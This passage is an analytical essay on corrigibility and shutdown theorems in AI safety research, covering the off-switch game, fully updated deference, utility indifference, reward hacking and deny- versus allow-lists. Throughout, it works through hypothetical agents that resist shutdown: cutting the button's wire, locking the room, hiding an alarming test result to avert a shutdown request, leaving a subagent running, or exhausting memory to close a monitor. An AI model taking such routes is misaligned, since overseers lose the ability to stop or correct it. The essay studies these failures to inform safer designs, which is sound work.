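Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sort everything the robot might do into three categories: acts that stop the human from switching it off, "by whatever means", acts that let her switch it off, and acts by which it switches itself off. Cutting a wire and locking a door both belong in the first category. This neatly handles an unknown number of routes, because the theorem applies to every act in a category, including those nobody has thought of.

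But the payoff table assigns a single value, U, to the whole first category. That is correct only if the robot always goes ahead with the act after bypassing the human. It could instead investigate further and drop the plan if the evidence turned out badly. The table omits this option, and a longer list of ways to disable the switch would not have revealed it, because it comes after the switch is disabled.

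Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list "adding more options" for the robot among the extensions to their model that need further work. They also concede that if the robot has other sources of information, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In one of their simulations, the robot has more acts to choose from, and a given incentive to defer then results in a greater loss of value. But it still either proposes an act or carries it out.

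Suppose the robot in the first example can tell from the human's old messages, with 95% accuracy, whether she would want the act. If it then decides alone, the expected value is 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10, or 5.5.

| Option | Human never errs | Human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 6 | 5.0 |
| Learn from other evidence, then decide alone | 5.5 | 5.5 |

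If the human never errs, the robot still defers. No other source of evidence could change that, because she already allows the act exactly when it is good. If she errs 10% of the time, deferring is the best of the first three options but worse than the fourth.

With three options, the robot tolerated an error rate of up to 40% from her, but with four the limit is 5%, the error rate of the messages it uses as evidence. Having the robot listen to her as well wouldn't help much. If she and the messages err independently, the messages are more likely to be right whenever the two disagree, so her answer never changes what the robot does.

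These numbers are illustrative, and the theorem's conclusion would still hold if the evidence were weaker. At 80% accuracy, for example, the fourth option is worth only 4.0 and the robot defers. But a more capable robot will probably be better at reading messages, while its supervisors may not get better at judging its plans.

Thorstad uses the off-switch game to argue that a shutdown request is a credible sign that continuing may end very badly, especially if people can express how worried they are, and that many agents would therefore come to prefer shutdown after receiving one. People probably make fewer mistakes with urgent requests than with routine ones. If they err only 2% of the time in the example, deferring is worth 5.8 and beats the fourth option. So the argument works for an agent that considers such a request more reliable than whatever else it knows, but it is hard to be sure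 in advance that an agent will.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection to deference applies even if no one makes a mistake. In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an AI believes that one of three utility functions is correct, that all three are equally likely, and that no outcome scores well on all of them. It also believes that humans pursue something close to the correct one. The AI starts to optimize the first function and sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button. It concludes that the first function must be wrong, which leaves the second and third at 50% each.

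The AI has five policies: continue with the first function, switch to the second, switch to the third, optimize the average of the second and third, or shut down and let the humans optimize instead. Suppose that specializing in one of the remaining functions scores 100 on that function and 0 on the other, that the best compromise scores 50 on both, and that humans would score 70 on whichever is right. Switching to either function or compromising then scores 50 on average. Continuing with a function the AI knows to be wrong scores less, say 0. Shutting down scores 70, so the AI prefers it, even though it is a better optimizer than the humans.

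Arbital then adds a sixth policy, which is to avoid shutdown, gather more evidence, and optimize whatever function the evidence favors. If the AI expects to identify the right function 95% of the time, this policy is worth 95. Any accuracy above 70% would beat shutting down.

In the four-option example, the robot stopped deferring because the human was less reliable than its other evidence. Here the humans know the answer, but the AI avoids shutdown because it can do more with the answer than they can, and shutting down would stop it from using its abilities. This motive doesn't arise in the original game, because a robot that defers still gets to carry out any act the human approves.

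If the AI can foresee that it will know more later, it has a reason to protect itself now, before it has finished learning. The problem's name refers to the end of that learning, when the AI has updated on all the evidence it can get and has no further use for human guidance.

One attempted repair is to make the AI believe that it can't find out which function is right. But the AI defers to humans only because it thinks their behavior tracks the right function, and if it does, the AI can learn the function by watching them. If human behavior carried no information about the right function, the AI would have no reason to defer. An AI that believes its uncertainty is permanent will eventually maximize the average of the functions it considers possible, as if that had always been its goal.

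### Whether the refusal would be a mistake

Russell doesn't accept this argument. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Russell replies to the sixth policy that "do nothing, keep observing" is one more act for the robot to propose. Unless the robot is already certain what the human will decide, it will announce the plan and let her stop it. Russell also sees no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

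The four-option example supports Russell as long as the human never errs. Suppose the robot proposes to read her messages and then decide. If the act is good, the plan is worth 9.5 to her and she approves. If the act is bad, the plan is worth −0.5 and she stops it. Proposing the plan is worth 0.6 × 9.5, or 5.7, which is more than the 5.5 the robot gets by going ahead unannounced. But if she errs 10% of the time, proposing the plan is worth only 5.11, and the robot does better by going ahead unannounced.

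Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring once it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, and that it can foresee this point and will defend itself until then. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the real disagreement is over whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell thought this would require an absurd prior, such as certainty that people want a universe full of paperclips, with doubt only about the color. If the error in the AI's final utility function loses people only 0.1% of the value they could have had, they are probably still far better off than they would be on their own. Yudkowsky expected any learning rule that people currently know how to state to end up far from human values. If somebody did find the right rule, the resulting AI would do what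 people want but still wouldn't let them edit the rule.

Defenders of utility uncertainty, the practice of keeping an agent unsure about its goal, reply more generally that updated deference isn't a strong argument against the approach. The AI refuses to shut down because it believes that shutdown would leave people worse off by their own preferences. The refusal is good for them if that belief is true, and if it is false, there is a fault in the AI's reasoning or its prior. For example, the prior may have given the true utility function zero probability. That would be a serious but separate problem, and errors in the code would damage almost any other design too.

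Learning the wrong values is a separate fault, but it is the reason for wanting a shutdown button. Many researchers expect to get the prior wrong, or expect human behavior to be consistent with several very different accounts of human values. They hoped that an agent that accepts correction would let them fix the resulting mistakes. Utility uncertainty doesn't ensure this, because after enough evidence the agent acts on the conclusions its prior led it to. The approach can still be useful, since an agent may stay uncertain for a long time and may be much safer during that time than one with a fixed goal, particularly if research on human preferences keeps pace with AI.

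On the narrower question of shutdown, the critics have the better case. People mostly need to stop an AI when it has learned the wrong values, and by then its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to let them.

### A robot with a sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through a case where the robot's model of human preferences may contain a bug. The robot can choose a safe act, worth 1 to the human, or a risky act that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. The programmers write the reward function correctly in 90% of cases. In the other 10% they make a sign error, so the robot expects to gain 54 when the human would lose 50. The robot doesn't know such an error is possible.

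A faulty robot always takes the risky act, whatever the human tells it, because it expects a payoff of either 2 or 54 and both are more than 1. In 5% of all cases the robot is faulty and the risky act is disastrous, and the human loses an average of 2.5 per game as a result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so she expects to lose overall whatever orders she gives.

Letting the human order a shutdown changes nothing, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey. Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down whenever it is told to. The human can now order the safe act and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. Her payoff is 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average.

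The hard-coded rule is a patch that works until the robot finds a way around it. Carey adds a path to the same reward that avoids every state in which the human can order a shutdown. The faulty robot takes that path, and the human again faces an expected loss.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably help either. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when nothing is wrong with it, and the human gets nothing. Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, which gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on. That works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward, for instance because the robot can use the button's hardware for something else.

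Theorem 1 assumes correct beliefs about what the human wants, so it doesn't apply to this robot. Carey chose the bug and the payoffs to make the failure clear, so the example doesn't show how often such failures would happen. In a comment under the post with Freedman, Gleave noted that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. Still, Carey is surely right that a shutdown button is for occasions when other safeguards have failed. Carey therefore recommends looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that people can verify.

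### More acts and more rounds

Even if the human makes no mistakes and the robot's prior is correct, the robot may refuse to shut down if it has other actions to try. The original game has only one action and one round, so the robot loses nothing by shutting down once the human rejects that action. Freedman and Gleave add a second action, many rounds, and the option to skip a turn without switching off.

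In their example, the game lasts 100 rounds. Act a is worth −1 each time and act b is worth +1, but the robot doesn't know this. It proposes a in the first round, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly infers that a isn't worth doing. Shutting off would be worth 0, but there are 99 rounds left in which b might turn out well. If the robot considers b equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, staying on to ask about b is worth about 49.5, so it skips a turn and proposes b. In general, the robot won't shut off while it has untried acts that might be good.

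Freedman and Gleave can restore deference by giving the human another option too. If she can say "wait" as well as "shut off", she can reject a and keep the robot available for b. A shutdown order then means that nothing the robot could do is worth doing, so it has no reason to disobey. But this requires her to know that b exists and what it's worth. Someone who hits the switch because a alarmed her may not have considered b.

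In longer games, the human's error rate should also rise with the length of the plan, because a plan that covers many rounds and branches with each of her answers is much harder to judge than one act. A robot that knows this will be more willing to overrule her. She could make her judgments easier by approving only plans in which the robot asks before every small step, but answering would take her time and attention. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would be safe but practically useless. If the game counts the time and attention that questions take, the robot's best policy will usually include some acts without asking.

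Freedman and Gleave don't regard all of this as dangerous, since the robots in their examples mostly pause, look for more information or behave cautiously, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that prompted the shutdown order. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and call for research on how far an agent can fall short of the strict definition before it becomes unsafe. In the comments, Gleave also doubted that strict corrigibility is desirable, because an assistant that asks only when it is really unsure would be more useful, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated.

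That proviso excludes Carey's faulty robot, which is sure that the risky act is better than the safe one and would have no reason to pause. The robots in Freedman and Gleave's examples behave cautiously because they believe the human when she rejects a plan. A robot that has learned to explain away her objections will skip the turn only if it has a better option.

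## Which shutdown theorems hold when the agent has more options

In the off-switch game, deferring was the best of the robot's three options, but it stopped being the best when the robot got a fourth. Some other shutdown theorems hold no matter how many options are added. Whether a theorem still holds depends on what the options in its model represent and on its conclusion about them.

### Lists and sortings

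A model's options can be a list of particular acts, such as cutting a wire, locking a door and getting on with the job, though no one expects such a list to be complete. A theorist can instead sort every possible act by its effect on the button, as Thornley does with Leave, Prevent and Cause. If the probability of a press is g when the agent leaves the button alone, any other act must lower that probability, raise it or keep it at g. These categories therefore cover acts that nobody has thought of yet.

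Sorting acts into kinds hides differences between acts of the same kind. In the worked example with five acts, cutting the wire and deleting the logs both count as Prevent, but the agent gains by cutting the wire and loses by deleting the logs. Soares and colleagues model a manipulative act as one that sets back the agent's ordinary work and makes a button press less likely, but they warn that innocent acts can also fit this description. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make sure that a new subagent obeys shutdown commands, and this might reassure the programmers and make them less inclined to press the button. Sorting by effect on the button would put this act in the same group as locking the door.

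Other acts, such as secretly building a copy that ignores the button, undermine shutdown without changing the probability of a press. Thornley's formal setting excludes such acts. In that setting, either someone has pressed the button in the next state and the agent shuts down at once, or the agent keeps running. The agent's act can change the odds of each state, but not what is likely to happen afterwards. The sorting is therefore complete only for acts that differ solely in their effect on the probability of a press.

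### What a new act does to a proof

A proof that an agent will comply with shutdown usually shows that complying is the best option in a set, which requires comparing it with every other option. Each new option needs a new comparison, and the claim fails if any option is better.

A comparison between two acts still holds when the agent gains other options. If cutting the wire is worth 99 to the agent and complying is worth 50, both values stay the same when it learns how to lock the room. The agent may still do neither, because a third act may be worth more than both. That act could be harmless. For example, the agent might ask the operator to delay any shutdown until the task is finished, expecting the operator to agree.

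Theorems showing that an agent won't simply comply with shutdown tend to still hold when the agent has more options, more so than theorems showing that it will comply. Proving that it won't requires only one act that the agent prefers to complying, and adding choices doesn't remove that act. But this applies only to choices the agent makes at the same moment. Later options can change the value of the acts being compared. In the off-switch example, bypassing the human was worth 2 when the robot could only go ahead with its plan, and 5.5 when it could study the evidence first.

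Some theorems apply to every act in the set, whatever the acts are. The utility indifference theorems of Soares and colleagues, for example, hold for any finite set of first acts, so they also cover a new act if the model has variables for everything relevant that the act does. Their model describes a first act by how likely it makes each observation and by the utilities that follow. The model then allows the agent one more act, so a new act that gives the agent a third turn requires a new model.

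### A shutdown payoff that is too low or too high

The first two theorems of Soares and colleagues are comparisons. In the model, the agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts once more. It gets its ordinary utility if nobody has pressed the button, and a fixed payoff c for shutting down if somebody has. Theorem 1 covers a payoff that is too low, which makes the agent pay to prevent a press. The advantage of preventing the press over the default act is

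δ × (v − c) − q × χ

Here δ is how much the act raises the chance that the button stays unpressed, v is the agent's payoff in that case, q is the chance that nobody would have pressed the button without the act, and χ is how much the act reduces the agent's payoff. For cutting the wire in the worked example, δ is 0.5, v is 99, q is 0.5 and χ is 1. If c is 60, the advantage is 0.5 × 39 − 0.5 × 1, or 19. The advantage falls to zero when c reaches 98.

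Theorem 2 covers the case where the agent's payoff after a press, c, is so high that the agent gives up task value to bring one about. Suppose the agent can alarm the operator, which raises the press probability from 0.5 to 0.9 but reduces the value of the task from 100 to 90. Alarming the operator is worth 0.1 × 90 + 0.9c, and complying is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5c. The agent prefers to alarm the operator if c is above 102.5.

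A payoff between 98 and 102.5 therefore makes compliance the best of the three acts, ahead of cutting the wire and alarming the operator, but new acts can narrow this range. If the agent finds a way to cut the wire that reduces its utility by only 0.1, the lower limit rises to 99.8. If it finds a way to make a press certain, the upper limit falls to 100, however much the act reduces its utility, because this model counts that reduction only when the button stays unpressed.

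Soares and colleagues note that as manipulation gets easier, the payoff has to come closer to the most utility the agent could get with the button unpressed, which is 100 in the example. At that value, the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely, but it is also indifferent between doing its job and making certain that someone stops it.

The designers can calculate this exact value only if they know all of the agent's options. Suppose the agent discovers a better method that raises the value of the task to 120, while the shutdown payoff stays at 100. Using the new method and leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 100, or 110. Using it and cutting the wire is worth 119, so the agent cuts the wire. The two theorems are still true, but the shutdown payoff is now too low to remove the incentive to cut the wire.

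### Leave, Prevent and Cause

Thornley's First Theorem applies to a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximizers. Under the theorem, an agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and Cause if it prefers what happens when someone presses it.

The theorem has six conditions. Backward Induction means that the agent predicts what it would do at the next step and uses that prediction to evaluate its current actions. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation means that it cares about tampering with the button only for the results. Better Chances means that if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y. Transitivity means that if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. The fifth condition makes it indifferent to moving probability between outcomes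 it considers equally good, and the sixth is Option Set Independence.

In the proof, all three acts lead to the same two states, pressed and unpressed. The agent doesn't mind which act it used, so it considers the unpressed state equally good after each of them, and likewise the pressed state. The acts then differ only in their probability of a press. If the agent prefers the unpressed state, Better Chances requires it to choose the act that makes a press least likely.

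This reasoning doesn't depend on there being three acts. An agent with twenty acts that differ only in their press probability will take the one that makes a press least likely. So the First Theorem extends easily to new acts, even though its conclusion is about which act is best. But its setting leaves out anything the agent loses by preventing a press. In the worked example, the agent prefers complying to deleting the logs, because deleting them would lose it 15. The First Theorem would imply the opposite preference, because deleting the logs lowers the press probability from 0.5 to 0.4. Thornley's Third Theorem allows for such losses.

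Under Option Set Independence, forbidding one route doesn't change how the agent ranks its other acts, so leaving the button alone doesn't become attractive while a better route remains.

People sometimes violate this condition. Someone who avoids taking the largest slice of cake out of politeness will choose a medium slice over a large one, but will take the large slice if there is also a huge one. An agent whose choices depend on the other options in a similar way could start or stop locking the room when the designers added or removed some other route. Nobody could then predict its behavior from comparisons between pairs of acts.

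Option Set Independence allows an agent to learn from a ban. In Thornley's framework, the value of an act depends on what the agent believes will follow from it. If the designers forbid cutting the wire, the agent may conclude that they would also punish it for locking the room. Locking the room then has worse expected results than before, and the agent may prefer to leave the button alone. The condition rules out only changes in ranking that come from the smaller option set itself. A patch can therefore discourage routes it doesn't cover, but only by changing the agent's beliefs about what would follow from them.

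### Agents that receive a request first

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem leaves out the most important event, a person asking the agent to stop. The theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked, and a request can change that preference, as it did for the dog.

Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to the model, in which a human may send a shutdown request. The agent updates its beliefs and then chooses among the same three acts. The request is evidence of danger, so it can make an agent that wanted to keep running prefer to be off. It also changes what the agent's acts mean. An agent that respects human preferences may not care in general whether it tampers with a button, but it will care after a person has asked it to shut down, so it no longer satisfies Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

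The evidence from a request doesn't refute the First Theorem, because an agent that has come to prefer shutdown falls under the theorem's other half and will try to cause a press. But forecasting that agents will resist requires further assumptions about what they believe and value, and Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't supply them. Thornley's Second Theorem partly fills this gap by suggesting that a useful agent will often have some preference about the button, but it doesn't establish whether the agent will prefer the button pressed or unpressed after an urgent request.

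The enlarged model also leaves out attempts to prevent the shutdown request, because the human acts before the agent does. Yet Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem requires that agents not make such attempts. An agent that always obeys requests may still try to prevent them. For example, the agent of Soares and colleagues prefers to shut down once someone has pressed the button, but if the shutdown payoff is too low, it will give up some utility to keep anyone from pressing it.

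Suppose an agent's work has a utility of 100 if no shutdown request comes. After a request, obeying has a utility of 60 and carrying on has a utility of 40, so the agent always obeys. If it expects a request half the time, its expected utility is 80. Now suppose it can hide some worrying results, which lowers its utility by 3 but reduces the chance of a request to 5%. Its expected utility is then 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 60 − 3, or 95. The agent therefore prefers to hide the results, even though it would obey any request it received.

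The result is different if the agent values requests as evidence. Suppose that something is badly wrong half the time, and that the operator notices and sends a request in exactly those cases. Carrying on is worth 100 when nothing is wrong and −100 when something is, in which case shutting down is worth 0. An agent that lets the requests come can expect 50. One that gives up 3 to suppress them can expect −3, because it carries on even when something is wrong. So Thorstad's point about evidence also gives the agent a reason not to suppress requests, as long as it thinks it couldn't find out about the problem in some other way. An agent that shuts down out of respect for requests has a similar reason only if that respect includes not avoiding them.

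Thorstad argues that defenders of the pessimistic view would have to assume that agents badly misunderstand human preferences or care little about them, even when people state them emphatically. That requirement is too strong for ordinary shutdowns, since the agent that hid its results did respect requests. It is more reasonable for the existential catastrophes Thorstad has in mind, because an agent that suppressed a warning of such a catastrophe would have to be unaware of the danger or not mind it.

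### What the human can't see

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the robot's three options but drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. The human is perfectly rational and wants exactly what the robot wants, but can still make a bad request because they lack information.

In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that is equally likely to be legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Both of them get the following payoffs if the code is run, and 0 if it isn't.

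| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always defers, the human should stop it on version 1.0 and let it continue on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern, the average rises to 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. Part of the benefit is that the human can tell the code is modern when the AI asks.

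If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could allow the two good combinations and stop the two bad ones, for an average of 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, or if the human already knows it. The original off-switch game is a special case of this result.

Smaller improvements in what the human can see or what the AI can tell her can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always defers when the human can see only the first digit of the version number, but when she can see the whole number, the AI runs one type of code without asking under the best policy. Giving the AI one more message it can send may also change it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

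Adding messages never lowers the best payoff the human and the agent can achieve, because they can ignore the new messages and do what they did before. But each addition can change which strategy is best and whether that strategy involves deference.

Garber and colleagues don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice. The human in their model also benefits when the AI bypasses her, since the two share a payoff. They point out that the shared payoff may leave out some of what people care about, in which case the lost deference matters.

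Adding another agent can also undo deference. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) describes two countries whose AI systems have both detected a cyber threat. If the other system is off, each gets 5 by waiting for human approval and 4 by acting, so it waits. If both wait, each gets 6. But if one expects the other to act, it gets 3 by acting too and only 2 by waiting. Both waiting and both acting are therefore stable, and two systems that would each defer alone may act because each expects the other to. Agrawal and colleagues chose these payoffs to illustrate the danger, so the example doesn't show how likely it is.

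### Rewards that agree on a list

Designers who patch a reward function hope that the patched version ranks the agent's possible behaviors as they would. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when an imperfect reward is safe in this sense. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every state, and a stochastic policy may have the agent choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. The paper calls two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the functions rank some pair of those policies in opposite orders.

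One of the paper's examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms, though it sometimes scores two sets equally when the owner prefers one. A reward that counts only the attic does reverse the owner's ranking in one case, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

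Skalse and colleagues prove that whether an imperfect reward can be safe depends on the set of policies. For any finite set and any true reward, there is another reward that isn't equivalent to the true one, isn't constant across the set, and never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies. No such reward exists for the set of all stochastic policies, because two rewards that never reverse each other's rankings there must rank every pair of policies identically, unless one of them is constant.

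*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to the result for finite sets of policies. The result fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line, where a policy's visit counts measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps weighted less. This is rare, and the contrast between finite sets and the set of all stochastic policies still holds.

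Geometry explains this contrast. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its visit counts, so under each reward function it rises fastest in one direction in the space of possible counts. If the policies fill a region of that space and two reward functions have different directions, some small step between policies raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. A finite set of scattered policies may contain no two that differ by such a step.

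For shutdown, suppose the designers in the worked example set a penalty of 50 for cutting the wire, which is just enough to make the agent comply. People would value cutting the wire at −1,000.

| Plan | Patched reward | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 50 | 50 |
| Comply, with slightly careless work | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Cut the wire | 49 | −1,000 |
| Comply, with a 1% chance of cutting the wire | 49.99 | 39.5 |

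The patched reward ranks the first three plans correctly, but it ranks the random plan above careless work, while people would rank it well below. To rule out all such reversals, the designers would have to set the penalty at exactly 1,099. With a smaller penalty, the agent would accept some small risks of cutting the wire that it shouldn't, and with a larger one, it would be too cautious.

An agent that reliably finds the highest-scoring plan would still comply, so these reversals matter mainly when the search is imperfect. A training process choosing between the careless plan and the random one would move towards the random one. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic doesn't help, because Skalse and colleagues show that those sets also fill a region. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since two policies can be in the wrong order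 without the agent ever encountering them. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample showing that the guarantee for finite policy sets doesn't always carry over to models that predict different results from the same acts. Designers with the right reward but the wrong press probabilities could therefore rank two policies in the wrong order, even when choosing from a finite list. The paper also limits how serious such mistakes can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the model's predictions for each step are off by at most 0.1%. If the agent effectively plans about 10 steps ahead, one policy can't be better by more than about 0.1 in the model while the other is better by more than about 0.1 in reality, out of a possible total of 10.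 At 100 steps, the same bound is about 10 out of 100.

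## Whether a list or a definition can cover every route

A patched agent works under a deny-list, which forbids certain acts and permits everything else. Such a list can be complete in a domain as small as tic-tac-toe. To make it complete, the designers have to know every act and what it does.

Both requirements quickly become hard to meet. An agent with only 20 commands and ten steps can choose among about 10 trillion sequences, and a route may consist of individually harmless commands. Designers can sometimes rule out huge numbers of sequences with a single argument, as engineers do when they prove that a program never writes outside its own memory. But the argument fails if the designers are wrong about what a command does.

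### One act with many effects

*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) shows how this can happen. It describes a genetic algorithm that could only set the switches connecting ten transistors on a circuit board. The aim was a 25 kHz oscillator with no capacitors. Transistors almost never start oscillating by chance, so Layzell made the score reward a strong output signal, even if it was noise.

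Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They acted as radios, amplifying signals from nearby computers, and those signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to get a good score.

The researchers could in principle have listed every switch setting, since there were finitely many, but the list would not have shown which settings produced radio receivers. That depended on the tracks, the room and the computers in it. Other circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to ground, and some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell also report that simulated circuits failed to oscillate, even though the simulation included all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical circuit.

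A deny-list for a shutdown button can fail in the same way, although the experiment had nothing to do with shutdown and a score that rewards noise tends to produce odd results. Suppose the stop command reaches an agent through a small program that needs some free memory. The designers forbid the agent from closing that program, editing its files or blocking its connection. Then the agent loads an unusually large data set, the computer runs out of memory, and the operating system closes the program. Loading data had always been harmless before, so a list of forbidden acts would have to either ban part of the agent's ordinary work or miss this route.

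Engineers normally deal with the problem by restricting their components. In conventional digital design, each element's output settles quickly at high or low, so the designer can ignore most of the underlying physics. Bird and Layzell accept that constraining the search would make the circuits easier to understand, but it would also rule out the unconventional designs they wanted. Designers could similarly give an agent a fixed amount of memory and keep the shutdown program on another machine. Their deny-list would then be more nearly complete, but only because the agent would have fewer ways to affect anything.

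### Permitting only known acts

An allow-list names the permitted acts and forbids everything else. Yudkowsky prefers this approach, in which an AI works within categories that people have actively approved, to a growing list of exceptions. Its main advantage is that forgetting to list an act only makes the agent less useful, which somebody will probably notice and complain about, whereas an act left off a deny-list may become a route. In the worked example with five acts, designers who permitted only the agent's ordinary work would have blocked the wire-cutting, the locked door and the deleted logs without thinking of any of them.

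Nobody can list every permitted movement of a robot, so an allow-list has to consist of categories. The article *conservative concept* uses numbers to show how narrow a category should be. Suppose an AI learns that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are acceptable. "All odd numbers" fits these examples, but it also admits −1 and 9 to the power 999. "Prime numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and admits far less. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still, but it lets the AI do nothing new. The aim is a simple category that admits as little as possible.

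The article's main example is an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. If the designers teach it by exclusion, they may show it a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin, then ricin, then radioactive iodine, and they are again patching one poison at a time. If the AI instead learns a narrow category from good burritos, it should buy ingredients at a shop and cook them, because that is how people made the examples. The category excludes poison because none of the good burritos contained any. It has to describe the burritos themselves, not just their appearance, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one.

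This approach makes the AI somewhat less useful, because the best plan is sometimes unusual. *Conservative concept* suggests that the AI could point out the unusual steps and ask the user to check them. If a task has 500 steps and 2% of them are unusual, the user has to answer ten questions. That may be acceptable for an important task, but it's a lot for making a cup of coffee.

A narrow category can also contain something dangerous, and a strong search may find it. Route E in the worked example was to schedule work for when the operator is usually away. Each act in that plan is ordinary, including starting work at six in the evening. An allow-list that describes single acts will therefore permit the plan, and one that describes whole plans will block it only if somebody thinks to specify acceptable working hours.

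The difficulty is much greater when the list permits a very broad act. A coding agent may have only three tools, which read files, edit files and run code. But running code includes nearly everything the computer can do, such as closing the program that monitors the agent or starting a copy of the agent on another machine. The designers then need a deny-list for what the code does, which is the kind of list the allow-list was meant to replace.

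The designers could narrow the permission to a few commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests. But tests are programs, so an agent that can edit a test file and then run the tests can run any code. The two permissions look modest separately, but together they amount to the broad one that the designers meant to remove.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter kind of allow-list. Designers start with a finite set of operations that provably have some desired property and preserve it when combined, and they build the whole system from those. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network finishes its computation in a fixed time, so a network with finitely many layers does too. Melo and colleagues point out that such a guarantee is easy to lose. If an agent calls the network in a loop until it gets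 a certain output, every call finishes but the loop may not. The test files show that "leaves the shutdown button working" is an even less promising property to build from.

The same paper describes a filter that checks every output against a standard and replaces any that fails with a harmless one. Any system that always finishes computing can have such a filter, and its filtered outputs are certain to meet the standard. As Melo and colleagues say, the main difficulty in practice is writing the standard. For shutdown, the standard would have to define what counts as tampering with the button.

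### Defining tampering

Soares and colleagues model manipulation with a general condition that covers any act that sets back the agent's ordinary work and makes a press of the shutdown button less likely. They say the condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. It isn't sufficient because innocent acts can meet it, as when the agent in their example takes extra trouble over a subagent.

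The condition isn't necessary because tampering may not set the work back. A robot that takes the wire out of its shutdown button to repair the coffee machine makes a press less likely and does its job better. Soares and colleagues describe a stranger case, in which an agent judges each act by how well its work would go if nobody pressed the button. A coin toss is worth 10 to this agent on heads and 0 on tails, and a mechanical arm will press the button on heads. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only on tails, so the agent values leaving the arm alone at 0. It values removing the arm at 5, the average of the two outcomes. The agent therefore removes the arm, which lowers the chance of a press from 50% to zero. The condition doesn't apply because the agent counts this as an improvement.

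If the definition didn't require that the work go less well, it would cover both of these cases. But it would also be far too broad, because an agent can make a press less likely by doing a good job.

| Act | Press less likely? | Work set back? | Does the condition apply? | Ordinary judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work so well that nobody wants to press | Yes | No | No | Fine |
| Take time to give the operator accurate good news | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually fine |
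| Take the button's wire to repair the coffee machine | Yes | No | No | Tampering |
| Question an order that may be fake | No | Perhaps | No | Depends on the order |
| Stop, but leave a subagent running | No | No | No | Tampering |

The condition classifies good work correctly only because good work happens to raise the agent's score. If a cleaning robot is scored on rooms cleaned per hour, slowing down to avoid bumping into people lowers both its score and the chance that somebody switches it off, so the condition classifies slowing down as manipulation. An agent can also do good work in a way that makes people depend on it too much to press the button. For example, it might keep a hospital's schedule in a form that nobody else can read, so that switching it off would leave the staff unable to find their patients.

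An agent can also tamper by reassuring the operator with true statements. Suppose it has ten test results, one of them alarming, and reports only the other nine. Its report is accurate, but the operator may not press the shutdown button because the alarming result is missing. To distinguish this from honest reporting, a definition of tampering needs some standard for what the operator ought to know.

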